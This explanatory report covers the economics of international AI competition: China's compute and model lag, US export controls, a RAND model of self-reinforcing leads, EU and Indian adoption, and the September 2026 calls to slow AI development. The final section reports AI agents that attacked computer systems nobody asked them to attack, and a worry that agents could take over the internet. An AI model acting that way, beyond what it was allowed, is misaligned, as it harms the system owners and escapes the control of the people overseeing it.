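China's share of compute depends on which chips one counts. The 10% figure covers chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones. Chinese companies owned a little over 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. By either count, the United States has several times as much. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses the rented chips without more information from cloud companies.

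Ten percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is roughly $10 billion a year. Revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because prices are low and a company that downloads a model may pay its developer nothing. But it matters for the next generation of models. Compute accounts for more than half of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, and a company with little revenue has to find investors to pay for it.

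The three-month figure compares models that the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may have some too, so nobody outside these companies knows the gap between their best systems. The figure also leaves out closed Chinese models, because it measures the gap to the best open model from any country, which is currently Chinese.

Benchmarks can also make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train for tests they have seen, so the private benchmarks probably measure the gap more accurately. Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index but only tenth on a test of more practical work, according to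 @IT.

A country whose best model is three months behind can be much further behind in how much AI it can use. Ten thousand copies of a slightly weaker model can do more work than a hundred copies of the best one. Estimating how much AI adds to each economy requires knowing how many copies run, what work they do and whether companies have reorganised around them. China may be ahead in reorganising some factories and power grids around AI.

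### What the controls have gained and cost

The case for the controls is strongest on China's access to compute. Chinese companies have risked prosecution, paid middlemen and rented chips abroad to use Nvidia hardware, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful. If the United States had fully enforced a ban on smuggling and remote access, China would have only slightly more than half the compute it has now.

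The controls explain only part of the American lead. American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway, because they have more revenue and easier access to capital. In a review, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT (2026), also identifies tight financing as a constraint on Chinese developers.

It is much harder to show that the controls have preserved an American lead in models. Epoch put the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's December figure is three. These estimates use different methods, but they show no sign that the gap keeps widening. One reason is that following costs less than leading. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, explains that leading American labs pay very high prices for new training tasks, and that Chinese labs buy similar ones later at a steep discount. Without the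 controls, the gap might have been smaller or China might have taken the lead, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

Opponents, above all Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. He expected China to spend $50 billion on AI chips in 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue there had fallen from $5.5 billion to $2.8 billion by late 2025, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*. Even the whole $50 billion would be about 12% of the $410 billion in sales that analysts expect from Nvidia this financial year. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips it can't sell in China. The loss would matter much more to Nvidia if American companies cut their spending on data centres.

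The argument about substitutes is stronger in the long run. A ban on American chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its chips, and they may not switch back. Beijing's reluctance to approve H200 purchases suggests this shift has already begun. That reluctance also weakens the case for selling, because China may buy only what it needs until its own chips improve. China had other reasons to want its own chip industry, including its economy's exposure to disruptions in chip supply, which Epoch estimates is 2.7 times that of the American economy.

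Controls on chips bring Huawei customers, but controls on chipmaking equipment and limits on memory stop it from making enough chips to serve them. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so it can't replace much of Nvidia's supply in 2026 or 2027, however many Chinese companies want to buy from it. The controls will therefore probably preserve a large American lead in compute for a few more years. If China learns to make its own high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking machines, most of that lead will disappear, and Nvidia will face a rival with a large home market.

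The licence decisions due by February 2027 will show how serious the United States is about restricting remote access to its chips. Alibaba and ByteDance use rented chips in Malaysia for ordinary business and also build advanced models. If BIS lets them keep most of that capacity, remote access will keep supplying much of China's compute. If it refuses, Chinese developers will have to smuggle in more American chips, use more Huawei chips or run fewer experiments.

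## RAND's model of when a lead in AI becomes permanent

The American lead in compute could fade, or it could generate income to pay for a larger one. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical model to work out when a lead fades and when it grows. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do any job a person can.

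A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead, so that the follower cannot realistically restore the balance. The idea is related to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination, but it requires neither military power nor any wish to dominate. Sytsma calls falling behind "essentially permanent" in his preface, but in his conclusions he says such an advantage need not last, and some followers in his simulations escape.

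### What makes up the income gap

Sytsma splits the income gap between the blocs into three parts:

$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Here $y$ is income per person, $\kappa$ is capital per person, $x$ is the quality of technology and $z$ is deployment, or how much AI adds to the human workforce. The capital share, $\alpha$, is 0.3. Each $\Delta$ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's value to the follower's, so zero means the two are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

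Suppose the leader's technology makes each hour of work 1.5 times as productive as the follower's, and its AI makes its effective workforce twice as large. If both blocs have the same capital per person, the leader's income is about 2.2 times the follower's (3 to the power 0.7). Higher productivity also attracts investment, and once capital has caught up, the income ratio rises to 3. Sytsma runs the model with both fast and slow investment, because a slow response gives the follower more time.

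### How a lead feeds itself

After the leader's head start ends, the gaps change according to three equations:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{change in } \Delta x &= \beta\,\Delta z - c_x\,\Delta x\\ \text{change in } \Delta z &= \rho\,\Delta x - c_z\,\Delta z\\ \text{change in } \Delta h &= \mu\,\Delta y - c_h\,\Delta h\end{aligned}$$

The leader uses AI more, which gives it more data and experience to improve the technology ($\beta$, learning from use). Better technology leads more firms to use AI ($\rho$, the effect of quality on use). Higher income pays for more hardware, $h$, such as chips and data centres ($\mu$, reinvestment).

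The three $c$ terms are the rates at which the gaps close when followers copy technology, adopt it and build their own factories. At a rate of 0.14 a year, a gap halves in about five years. If the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, an extra term limits deployment, and learning then depends on the hardware the leader has.

Sytsma finds two ways for a lead to keep growing without recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He calls one the development flywheel. It needs learning from use and the pull of quality to be stronger together than the forces that close the gaps:

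$$\beta\rho > c_x c_z$$

Suppose the technology gap closes at a rate of 0.15 a year and the deployment gap at 0.20. The product of these rates is 0.03, and the lead grows if the product of the two feedbacks is larger. If both feedbacks are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows. A technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of 1 (0.2 ÷ 0.20), which in turn supports a technology gap of 1.33 (0.2 ÷ 0.15). If both feedbacks are 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the lead fades, because the same loop turns a technology gap of 1 into 0.75.

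A growing lead can still widen very slowly. With feedbacks of 0.2, the gaps eventually widen by only about 2.7% a year. A leader that was 30% richer than its rival would be 69% richer 26 years later.

Reinvestment can also sustain a lead when hardware is scarce. The leader spends its extra income on chips, learns from running more AI, and earns more again. If investment responds quickly, the lead grows when

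$$\beta\mu > c_x(c_h - \mu)$$

If learning from use is 0.2, the technology gap closes at 0.15 and the hardware gap closes at 0.20, a lead fades with reinvestment of 0.05 but grows with reinvestment of 0.10. In the first case, the left side of the condition is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the right side is 0.15 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.0225. In the second, the two sides are 0.02 and 0.015. Sytsma equates reinvestment of 0.10 with spending 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. By the same conversion, the American build-out, at about 2.5% of GDP, would not sustain a lead at these closing rates even with the strongest learning he considers.

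### The 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of fast or slow investment and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. For each run he drew the other inputs at random from wide ranges. Just over half (2,024) reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. In another 28% the lead tended to grow but the gap stayed below that level, and the leader ended up about 30% richer on average. In the remaining 21% the lead tended to fade.

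A hundredfold gap in income would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years, which takes explosive growth. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income every year.

| What drove the gap | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap | Share of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement present | 1,942 | 96% |
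| Reinvestment in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Development flywheel | 2 | 0.1% |

The shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the technology gap's closing rate evenly from the range −0.50 to 0.30. A negative rate means the gap widens by itself, which represents self-improvement. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore included self-improvement, and 78% of these reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500. If a tenth of the runs had included self-improvement instead of five eighths, the overall share reaching that gap would have been about 13%.

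The −0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. A leader with a constant speed advantage adds the same amount to the logarithmic gap every year, but the model multiplies the rate by the current gap, so the yearly increase keeps growing.

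If a leader's technology is 1.65 times as good as the follower's and the rate is −0.25, a constant speed advantage of that size would make it about 245 times as good after 20 years. In the model, the speed advantage grows with the lead, and the ratio after 20 years is a number with 33 digits. Recursive self-improvement would be expected to produce some acceleration, but the estimate doesn't show that it would be this strong. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large size.

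The inputs for learning from use and for how strongly quality attracts users are even less certain. Sytsma found no historical evidence for either, so he let both vary between 0 and 1. With ranges that wide, about 86% of random draws without self-improvement satisfy the flywheel's inequality. Yet the flywheel produced only two gaps of a hundredfold, because hardware shortages usually limited deployment growth. In this model, chips and power limit a leader much more than a lack of users.

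A longer head start made the gaps larger. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after two years. With slow investment, it rose from 39% to 58%. But the share of leads that faded stayed near 20%, because neither of the model's inequalities contains the length of the head start.

### What the follower can do

Sytsma also reran the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, this time with the follower intervening when the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced compute and the supplies it needs for more hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

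| Intervention | Strength | Runs with self-improvement | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

A follower counts as successful if the gap stayed below a hundredfold, even if it ended up 60 times poorer than the leader. The last column is based on only about 80 runs.

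Acting earlier helped most in runs with self-improvement. In those runs, strong denial prevented about 25% of the hundredfold gaps if it began early, compared with 11.5% if it began at the fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength. His results support this less well for the runs without self-improvement, where strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. When denial began at the fivefold gap, making it strong instead of weak tripled its success rate.

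These simulations are of little use for judging American export controls, because in the model the follower restricts the leader. A closer parallel would be China withholding rare earths from American chip and server makers. But the equations include only the gaps between leader and follower, so a higher closing rate could also represent a follower that copies faster. A follower might find copying easier than cutting off a richer rival's supplies.

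### Labour, trade and accidents

Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. In an appendix he relaxes this, so that 1% more AI labour raises the effective workforce by $s$ percent:

$$s = \frac{(\eta a)^{\epsilon}}{1+(\eta a)^{\epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\eta a$ is the amount of AI labour relative to human labour, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If there is 16 times as much AI labour as human labour and the elasticity is 2, then 1% more AI labour adds 0.8% to the effective workforce. Sytsma notes that this effect approaches 1% as AI labour grows, and concludes that a decisive advantage is still possible, though it may arrive at a different time.

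That reply works only if the elasticity is above one. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same 1% of extra AI adds 0.06%, and the effect shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows. Acemoglu, like Jones and Tonetti, assumes an elasticity of 0.5 or less between tasks, which is a slightly different measure but makes a low value plausible here. If the value is low, deployment could no longer widen the income gap without limit, although a growing lead in technology quality still could.

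The model includes flows of capital but not other trade. In another appendix, Sytsma explains that the closing rates stand in for everything that spreads through trade, foreign investment and people who change jobs. He adds that if the leader exported products made with AI, both blocs might benefit, and the follower might have less reason to develop its own. The omission matters because the American chip supply depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands. An American-led bloc that included both would fit the model better than the United States alone.

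Sytsma also assumes that AGI does what its operators intend, and leaves out misuse and loss of control. A leader that raced ahead and caused a serious accident could lose its lead and much else. Omitting such accidents makes a lead look more secure and more valuable than it would be.

### Why leads might erode

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) takes trade into account. In its argument for a lasting lead, growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, so the largest economy pulls away. But countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To pull away, a country or alliance would need more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have. If AI raised America's share as much as the industrial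 revolution raised Britain's, the United States alone would have about 70%.

The essay treats copying as a more serious obstacle than trade to one country outgrowing the rest. A leader has to discover each technology, while others can take apart its robots, train models on its models' answers or hire its engineers. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If their AI showed workers in a German factory how to build better robots, the robots and much of the practical knowledge would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, which would mean blocking profitable sales by its own companies.

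A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would largely stop once AI did all the research, because no human would know the secrets any more. That might protect a laboratory's methods, but customers could still study the finished product.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* looks at what has happened to AI leads so far. The 2025 article reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI infrastructure. Its explanations include published models, leaks and mobile staff. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their first degree in China. The lag is still short in late 2026, at 93 days for the best open-weight model by the count in Raschka (2026), in *How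 Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

This evidence covers only the quality of AI models, while the leader in Sytsma's model also has more hardware and uses AI more. Income can stay with the leader even when its technology spreads, as the revenue of closed models shows. Learning from use may also get stronger. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may be able to train their models directly on feedback from users. Developers see much less of that feedback when customers download a model and run it themselves.

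The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that long-run economic power depends more on how widely a country uses a general technology than on who invents it. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he attributes Britain's industrial lead to the gradual spread of iron machinery through its whole economy, not to the fast-growing cotton industry. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, describes the rival theory that countries rise by dominating a few leading industries.

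Ding's argument allows for lasting leads, since a country that adopts a technology faster than its rivals can stay ahead for decades. But it also suggests that one country could lead in AI models and another in AI use. China, for example, might trail in models and chips but use AI in its factories sooner. Sytsma's simulations leave out that possibility because they always give the same bloc the head start in technology, deployment and hardware.

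In another simulation, from *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States stays ahead as long as AI mainly helps people work. Once AI produces things by itself, the number and abilities of AI agents matter more, and China may narrow the gap or even overtake the United States. To do so, China would need to run enough agents, which its shortage of compute makes doubtful.

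The short lag between models is the best evidence so far against a lead that widens itself, but it covers only released models and a period in which people still direct the research. The lag could also become misleading if research speeds up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a race between a leader and a follower, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's level from how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead. If AI made the leader's research ten times as fast, a follower three months behind would be missing 30 months of progress at today's pace. Unless it could copy that progress or speed up its own research, it would need 30 months to catch up, even if the leader stopped.

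## The European Union and India: gaining from AI made elsewhere

The United States makes most of the leading AI models, but people in some other countries use AI more. The Council on Foreign Relations essay *AI's Economic Winners* cites Microsoft figures on generative AI use in the second half of 2025, when the UAE and Singapore were among the heaviest users relative to population and the United States ranked 24th. A country can therefore adopt AI quickly without building leading models, but it is harder to say how much richer that makes it. The European Union may have to pay foreign suppliers a growing share of its gains, and India also earns much of its export income from office work that AI can do.

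### Why Europeans use AI less at work

Bick, Blandin and colleagues compared AI use in Europe and the United States in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper for a conference at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They surveyed workers in the United States, Germany, the UK, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, with about 5,000 respondents per country in mid-2025 and 3,000 in early 2026. They drew respondents from an online panel and weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. They also used official surveys of firms.

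| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI for their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% (from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK) |
| Working time saved, averaged over all workers | 2.3% | 1.4% (from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in the UK) |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% (EU) |

The figures for firms are low because they leave out uses such as marketing and accounting. About 20% of EU firms used AI for at least one purpose, with more than 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden but less than 10% in Poland, Greece and Romania. The gap in AI use between American and European workers is also growing. The American rate rose by 3.6 percentage points between the two surveys, while the rates in Germany, France and Italy rose by at most 1.1 points.

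Part of the gap comes from differences in workers and their jobs. University graduates are about 25 percentage points more likely than other workers to use AI, so a country with 10 points fewer graduates than the United States would have an adoption rate about 2.5 points lower for that reason alone. Bick and colleagues did a similar calculation for education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size together, and found that these differences explain 6.1 points of the 10.9-point average gap. They explain all of Sweden's gap but none of the UK's.

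Employers seem to explain most of the rest. Among workers whose employer provided no AI tools or training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if it didn't. After the researchers account for encouragement, the average gap almost disappears. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the study, concludes that management practices drove most of the difference, but the study shows only a correlation. Managers are more likely to encourage AI where it is already useful, so successful use may have led to some of the encouragement.

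Firms in a European Central Bank survey mentioned a lack of AI skills more often than any other obstacle, CFR reports. Yet Bick and colleagues find that training makes no difference to adoption once they account for encouragement and access to tools. Managers may therefore increase adoption more by providing AI tools and encouraging staff to try them than by organising training.

So far, the adoption gap has had little effect on European productivity. If workers put all the time they saved to good use, the difference in time saved, 0.9% of working time, would leave European output per hour about 0.9% lower than it would be with American levels of use. According to Bick and colleagues, output per hour rose by 88% in the United States between 1995 and 2025, but by only 30% in the euro area. That is a difference of about 1.25 percentage points in annual growth, so the AI gap is smaller than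 the amount by which the euro area fell behind in an average year.

AI probably did not cause most of the larger productivity gains that appear in industry data. European industries with an AI adoption rate 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 percentage points more productivity growth over the periods ending in 2024, but there was no clear link from 2015 to 2019. The average user in the surveys saves about 6% of working time, so 10 percentage points more users would save only about 0.6% of total working time. Well-managed industries may be quicker both to adopt AI and to become more productive in other ways.

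### The EU's plans for its own compute

The EU's largest AI programme is meant to relieve its shortage of compute. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies' models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Europe's best-known model developer is the French company Mistral.

The EU and its member states have made some progress with smaller sites. Through EuroHPC JU, their joint supercomputing organisation, they are investing €2.6 billion in 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries. The factories give companies and researchers access to computers and advice. Some are running and others are still under construction.

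The next step is to build up to seven "gigafactories". Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Very little of the €30 billion investment often attributed to the programme is certain.

| Money for the gigafactories | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
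| Private investment | At least €20 billion | Hoped for |
| EU and national funding | Up to €10 billion | Mostly depends on budgets that politicians have yet to agree |
| Firm EU commitment (part of the row above) | About €1 billion | Available, and member states should match it |

Most public support will come as advance purchases of computing time, which guarantee the operators some income. The European Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion of public money, Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but the deadline is now 30 December for one group of projects, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, and apparently 4 February 2027 for the other. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Diário de Notícias that national governments had asked for more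 time to arrange their share of the money. Construction has not begun. The sites are expected to open within 18 months of selection, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), so most will open in 2028 at the earliest.

Even if the EU raises the full €30 billion, all seven sites together would cost less than one American campus of one gigawatt. They would also run on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and in its trade deal with the United States the EU committed to buying $40 billion of American AI chips, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. European ownership would protect users if an American cloud company cut them off, but it would not help Europe get new chips if Washington restricted exports. Chips already installed would keep working.

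Some potential bidders doubt they would find enough customers. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that very few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models, citing anonymous sources quoted by another outlet. The sources estimate that about 70% of demand is for running existing models, while the tender requires an even split between training and use. This is weak evidence, but it fits the adoption figures. An Italian manufacturer that doesn't use the AI already on sale is unlikely to start because Europe has trained another model. The gigafactories make more sense as insurance against losing access to foreign AI than as a way to raise productivity soon.

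### What dependence costs

At today's subscription prices, European users keep most of the benefit of foreign AI. The average AI user in the surveys saved about 2.3 hours in a 40-hour week. At an assumed labour cost of €30 an hour, that time is worth about €300 a month, while a standard ChatGPT subscription costs around €20. If a third of the EU's roughly 200 million workers subscribed, it would cost about €16 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP.

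The bill could become much larger once companies pay for AI agents that do whole jobs. Van Nieuwerburgh calculated that American AI capacity built by 2032 would eventually need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year. If the EU paid 14% of that, in line with its share of world GDP, it would send about $500 billion a year abroad, or more than 2% of its own GDP. That might still be a good bargain, but suppliers' prices would noticeably affect European incomes.

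The gain also depends heavily on whether workers replaced by AI find new jobs. Suppose a European insurer replaces an employee who costs €50,000 a year with an American AI service that costs €10,000. The insurer's profit rises by €40,000. If the employee finds an equally well-paid job, European income also rises by €40,000. If the employee finds no other work, European income falls by €10,000, because the employee loses €50,000 in wages, the insurer keeps €40,000 of that as profit, and the remaining €10,000 goes to the American provider.

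Governments could lose tax revenue even where the country gains overall. If taxes and social contributions made up 40% of the employee's cost, the government loses €20,000. A 25% tax on the insurer's extra profit recovers €10,000. The AI company probably pays most of its own profit tax elsewhere. The lost revenue returns if the employee finds similar work, so this is a serious problem mainly when AI replaces people faster than new jobs appear.

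Losing access altogether would be worse. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that governments and hospitals need control of the "turn-on and turn-off button" for their AI. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument, but the risk is real. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, and in November the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to chips over the internet.

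Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that President Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland have made Europeans more worried about relying on American suppliers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, argued at the summit that countries should build their own AI capabilities on American technology because complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic. He is probably right about self-sufficiency, but a hospital can prepare for an interruption in service without it, for example by keeping a downloaded model as a backup and arranging in advance for computers to run it.

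### India's exports of office work

Indian companies write software, process insurance claims and answer customer calls for clients around the world. Nasscom, the industry's trade association, put these exports at about $224 billion in the year to March 2025, a little under 6% of Indian GDP. The industry employed about 5.8 million people.

These companies have traditionally charged for their workers' time, so AI threatens their income. Suppose a bank in Ohio pays for 100 programmers in Bengaluru, and AI allows 50 to do the same work. At the same hourly rate, the Indian company loses half its revenue from the bank unless the bank orders more software. The bank could also stop buying from India and have its own staff use AI agents to write the software.

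More efficient work can increase employment if demand grows enough. The Council of Economic Advisers gives the example of coal, whose use rose in the nineteenth century as engines became more efficient, an effect known as Jevons' paradox. For Indian programmers to benefit, their companies would have to pass the savings on in lower prices, and customers would have to order enough extra software to more than offset the fall in hours per program. That is plausible for software, since many firms have projects they can't afford at current prices. It is less likely for insurance claims, because lower processing costs don't increase the number of accidents.

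Hiring has already slowed. The industry added about 126,000 workers in the year to March 2025, compared with around 450,000 three years earlier. Most of the decline probably came from the end of the pandemic boom in technology spending, because AI agents were still fairly weak in 2024. In July 2025 the largest company, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, but its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch rather than AI.

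At home, AI could give Indians cheap access to expertise that is scarce or expensive. A nurse in a village clinic could get help with an unusual rash, and a small furniture maker could have a contract drafted in English. India is already Anthropic's second-largest market. But useful advice doesn't guarantee a good result. Bick and colleagues describe an experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser running on GPT-4. Revenue rose by 15% for businesses that had been doing well and fell by 10% for those that had been struggling. The two groups of entrepreneurs received similar advice but followed different parts of it.

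By a rough calculation, if AI reduced India's software and office-service exports by a fifth, the direct loss would be about 1.1% of GDP, and the rest of the economy would have to produce about 1.2% more to make up for it. That 1.2% is slightly less than the share of working time AI already saves in Europe. But nearly half of Indian workers are in farming, where a chatbot saves much less time than in an office. The losses would also fall heavily on a few cities, such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad, while the gains would be spread across the country.

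### India's $200 billion of announced investment

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology within two years. Other totals from the summit reached $250 billion. Nolan reports that the largest pledges cover a much longer period. The conglomerate Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. Spread evenly, these two pledges would bring about $50 billion in the first two years, about a quarter of the minister's figure. Microsoft had already committed its $17.5 billion in 2025, before the summit.

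The more specific projects are far smaller. TCS and the American chipmaker AMD plan up to 200 megawatts of AI capacity. At the American cost of $41 billion per gigawatt, $200 billion would pay for almost 5 gigawatts, about 25 times as much. The investment firm Blackstone led a $600 million investment in the cloud company Neysa. In early 2026 the government's IndiaAI Mission was offering start-ups and researchers about 38,000 AI processors at subsidised prices. That is half the minimum number for one of the EU's smaller gigafactories, though it excludes chips that private companies use themselves.

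Data centres need few staff once they are running, so they won't replace many lost office jobs even if companies build everything they have promised. Their main benefits for India would be cheaper compute and a share of the profits. Mukesh Ambani, who runs Reliance, calls the cost of compute the main obstacle to AI adoption, though he also plans to sell compute.

### A second Great Divergence?

Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI could cause a second one. It compared countries on AI investment, performance and adoption and concluded that the United States generally comes first, China second and the EU third. For example, private companies invested $109 billion in AI in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China. These figures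 show who is building AI, but not whether other countries will grow more slowly as a result.

The 2022 paper *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* by Alonso and colleagues describes how AI could make countries diverge. Their model has a rich country and a poor one that differ only in productivity. Both can use "robots", meaning any capital that replaces workers. Wages are higher in the rich country, so robots save more money there and firms use more of them.

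Suppose a robot costs $30,000 a year and does one person's work. It saves $30,000 in a country where that person earns $60,000, but nobody buys it where the same work costs $5,000. If the robot's price falls to $15,000, the saving in the rich country grows to $45,000, and the robot still isn't worth buying in the poor one. Investors therefore earn more by moving money to the rich country. In the model, this loss of investment lowers the poor country's GDP for a time.

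In another version of the model, where robots replace only unskilled workers, the poor country can lose permanently. Goods that need a lot of unskilled labour become cheaper on world markets, so a country that mainly exports them earns less. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, this version also gives the paper's largest gain for the United States. Generative AI fits the assumption poorly, because it is better at office work than at manual work such as sewing. But a similar fall in prices could also hurt skilled exporters, such as India's software companies.

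The International Monetary Fund also expects larger gains in rich countries. Its 2025 working paper *The Global Impact of AI*, by Cerutti and colleagues, estimates that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The estimate is based on how much each country's industries could use AI, how prepared the country is and whether it can get the technology. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it, partly because poor countries have fewer office jobs in which AI can help.

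Current use only partly fits this pattern. According to the Council, middle-income countries accounted for half of global generative AI use in 2024, more than their share of the world economy, while low-income countries accounted for less than 1%. Poor countries often lack reliable electricity, internet access and digital skills, and AI may work badly in their languages.

The gain from AI also depends on its price. A worker who saves 2.3 hours a week saves about 10 hours a month. In a poor country where the wage is $2 an hour, that time is worth $20, roughly the price of a monthly ChatGPT subscription, so an employer gains nothing by paying for it. In Europe the same subscription brought a benefit of about €300. If the price fell to $2, the employer in the poor country would gain $18 a month for each worker.

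The best argument against a new divergence is that countries can gain from AI made elsewhere. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones, and competition between companies that run them for customers should keep prices low. Many developing countries adopted mobile phones without first building landlines, and the Council suggests that smartphones could spread AI in a similar way. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer raises prices or a foreign government objects.

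Cheap models do less to offset the other two causes of divergence. Investors can still earn more by building data centres in rich countries. Microsoft plans to invest $50 billion across the developing world by 2030, but the largest American technology companies are spending many times that in 2026 alone, much of it in the United States. Cheap AI can also reduce the price of what a poor country sells. A clinic in Bihar can use a free model, but an American bank may use the same model for work it used to buy from firms in Bengaluru.

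## The September 2026 calls to slow AI development: what delay costs and what it buys

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed the same day. They are among the people with the most influence over how fast AI improves, while countries that buy their AI from abroad have little. Slower progress would delay some of AI's economic gains. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the danger and on what rivals do in the meantime.

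### From Amodei's essay to the White House accord

In June, Anthropic had already suggested slowing or suspending development, and in July Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development.

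In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is a security incident in which AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

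Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
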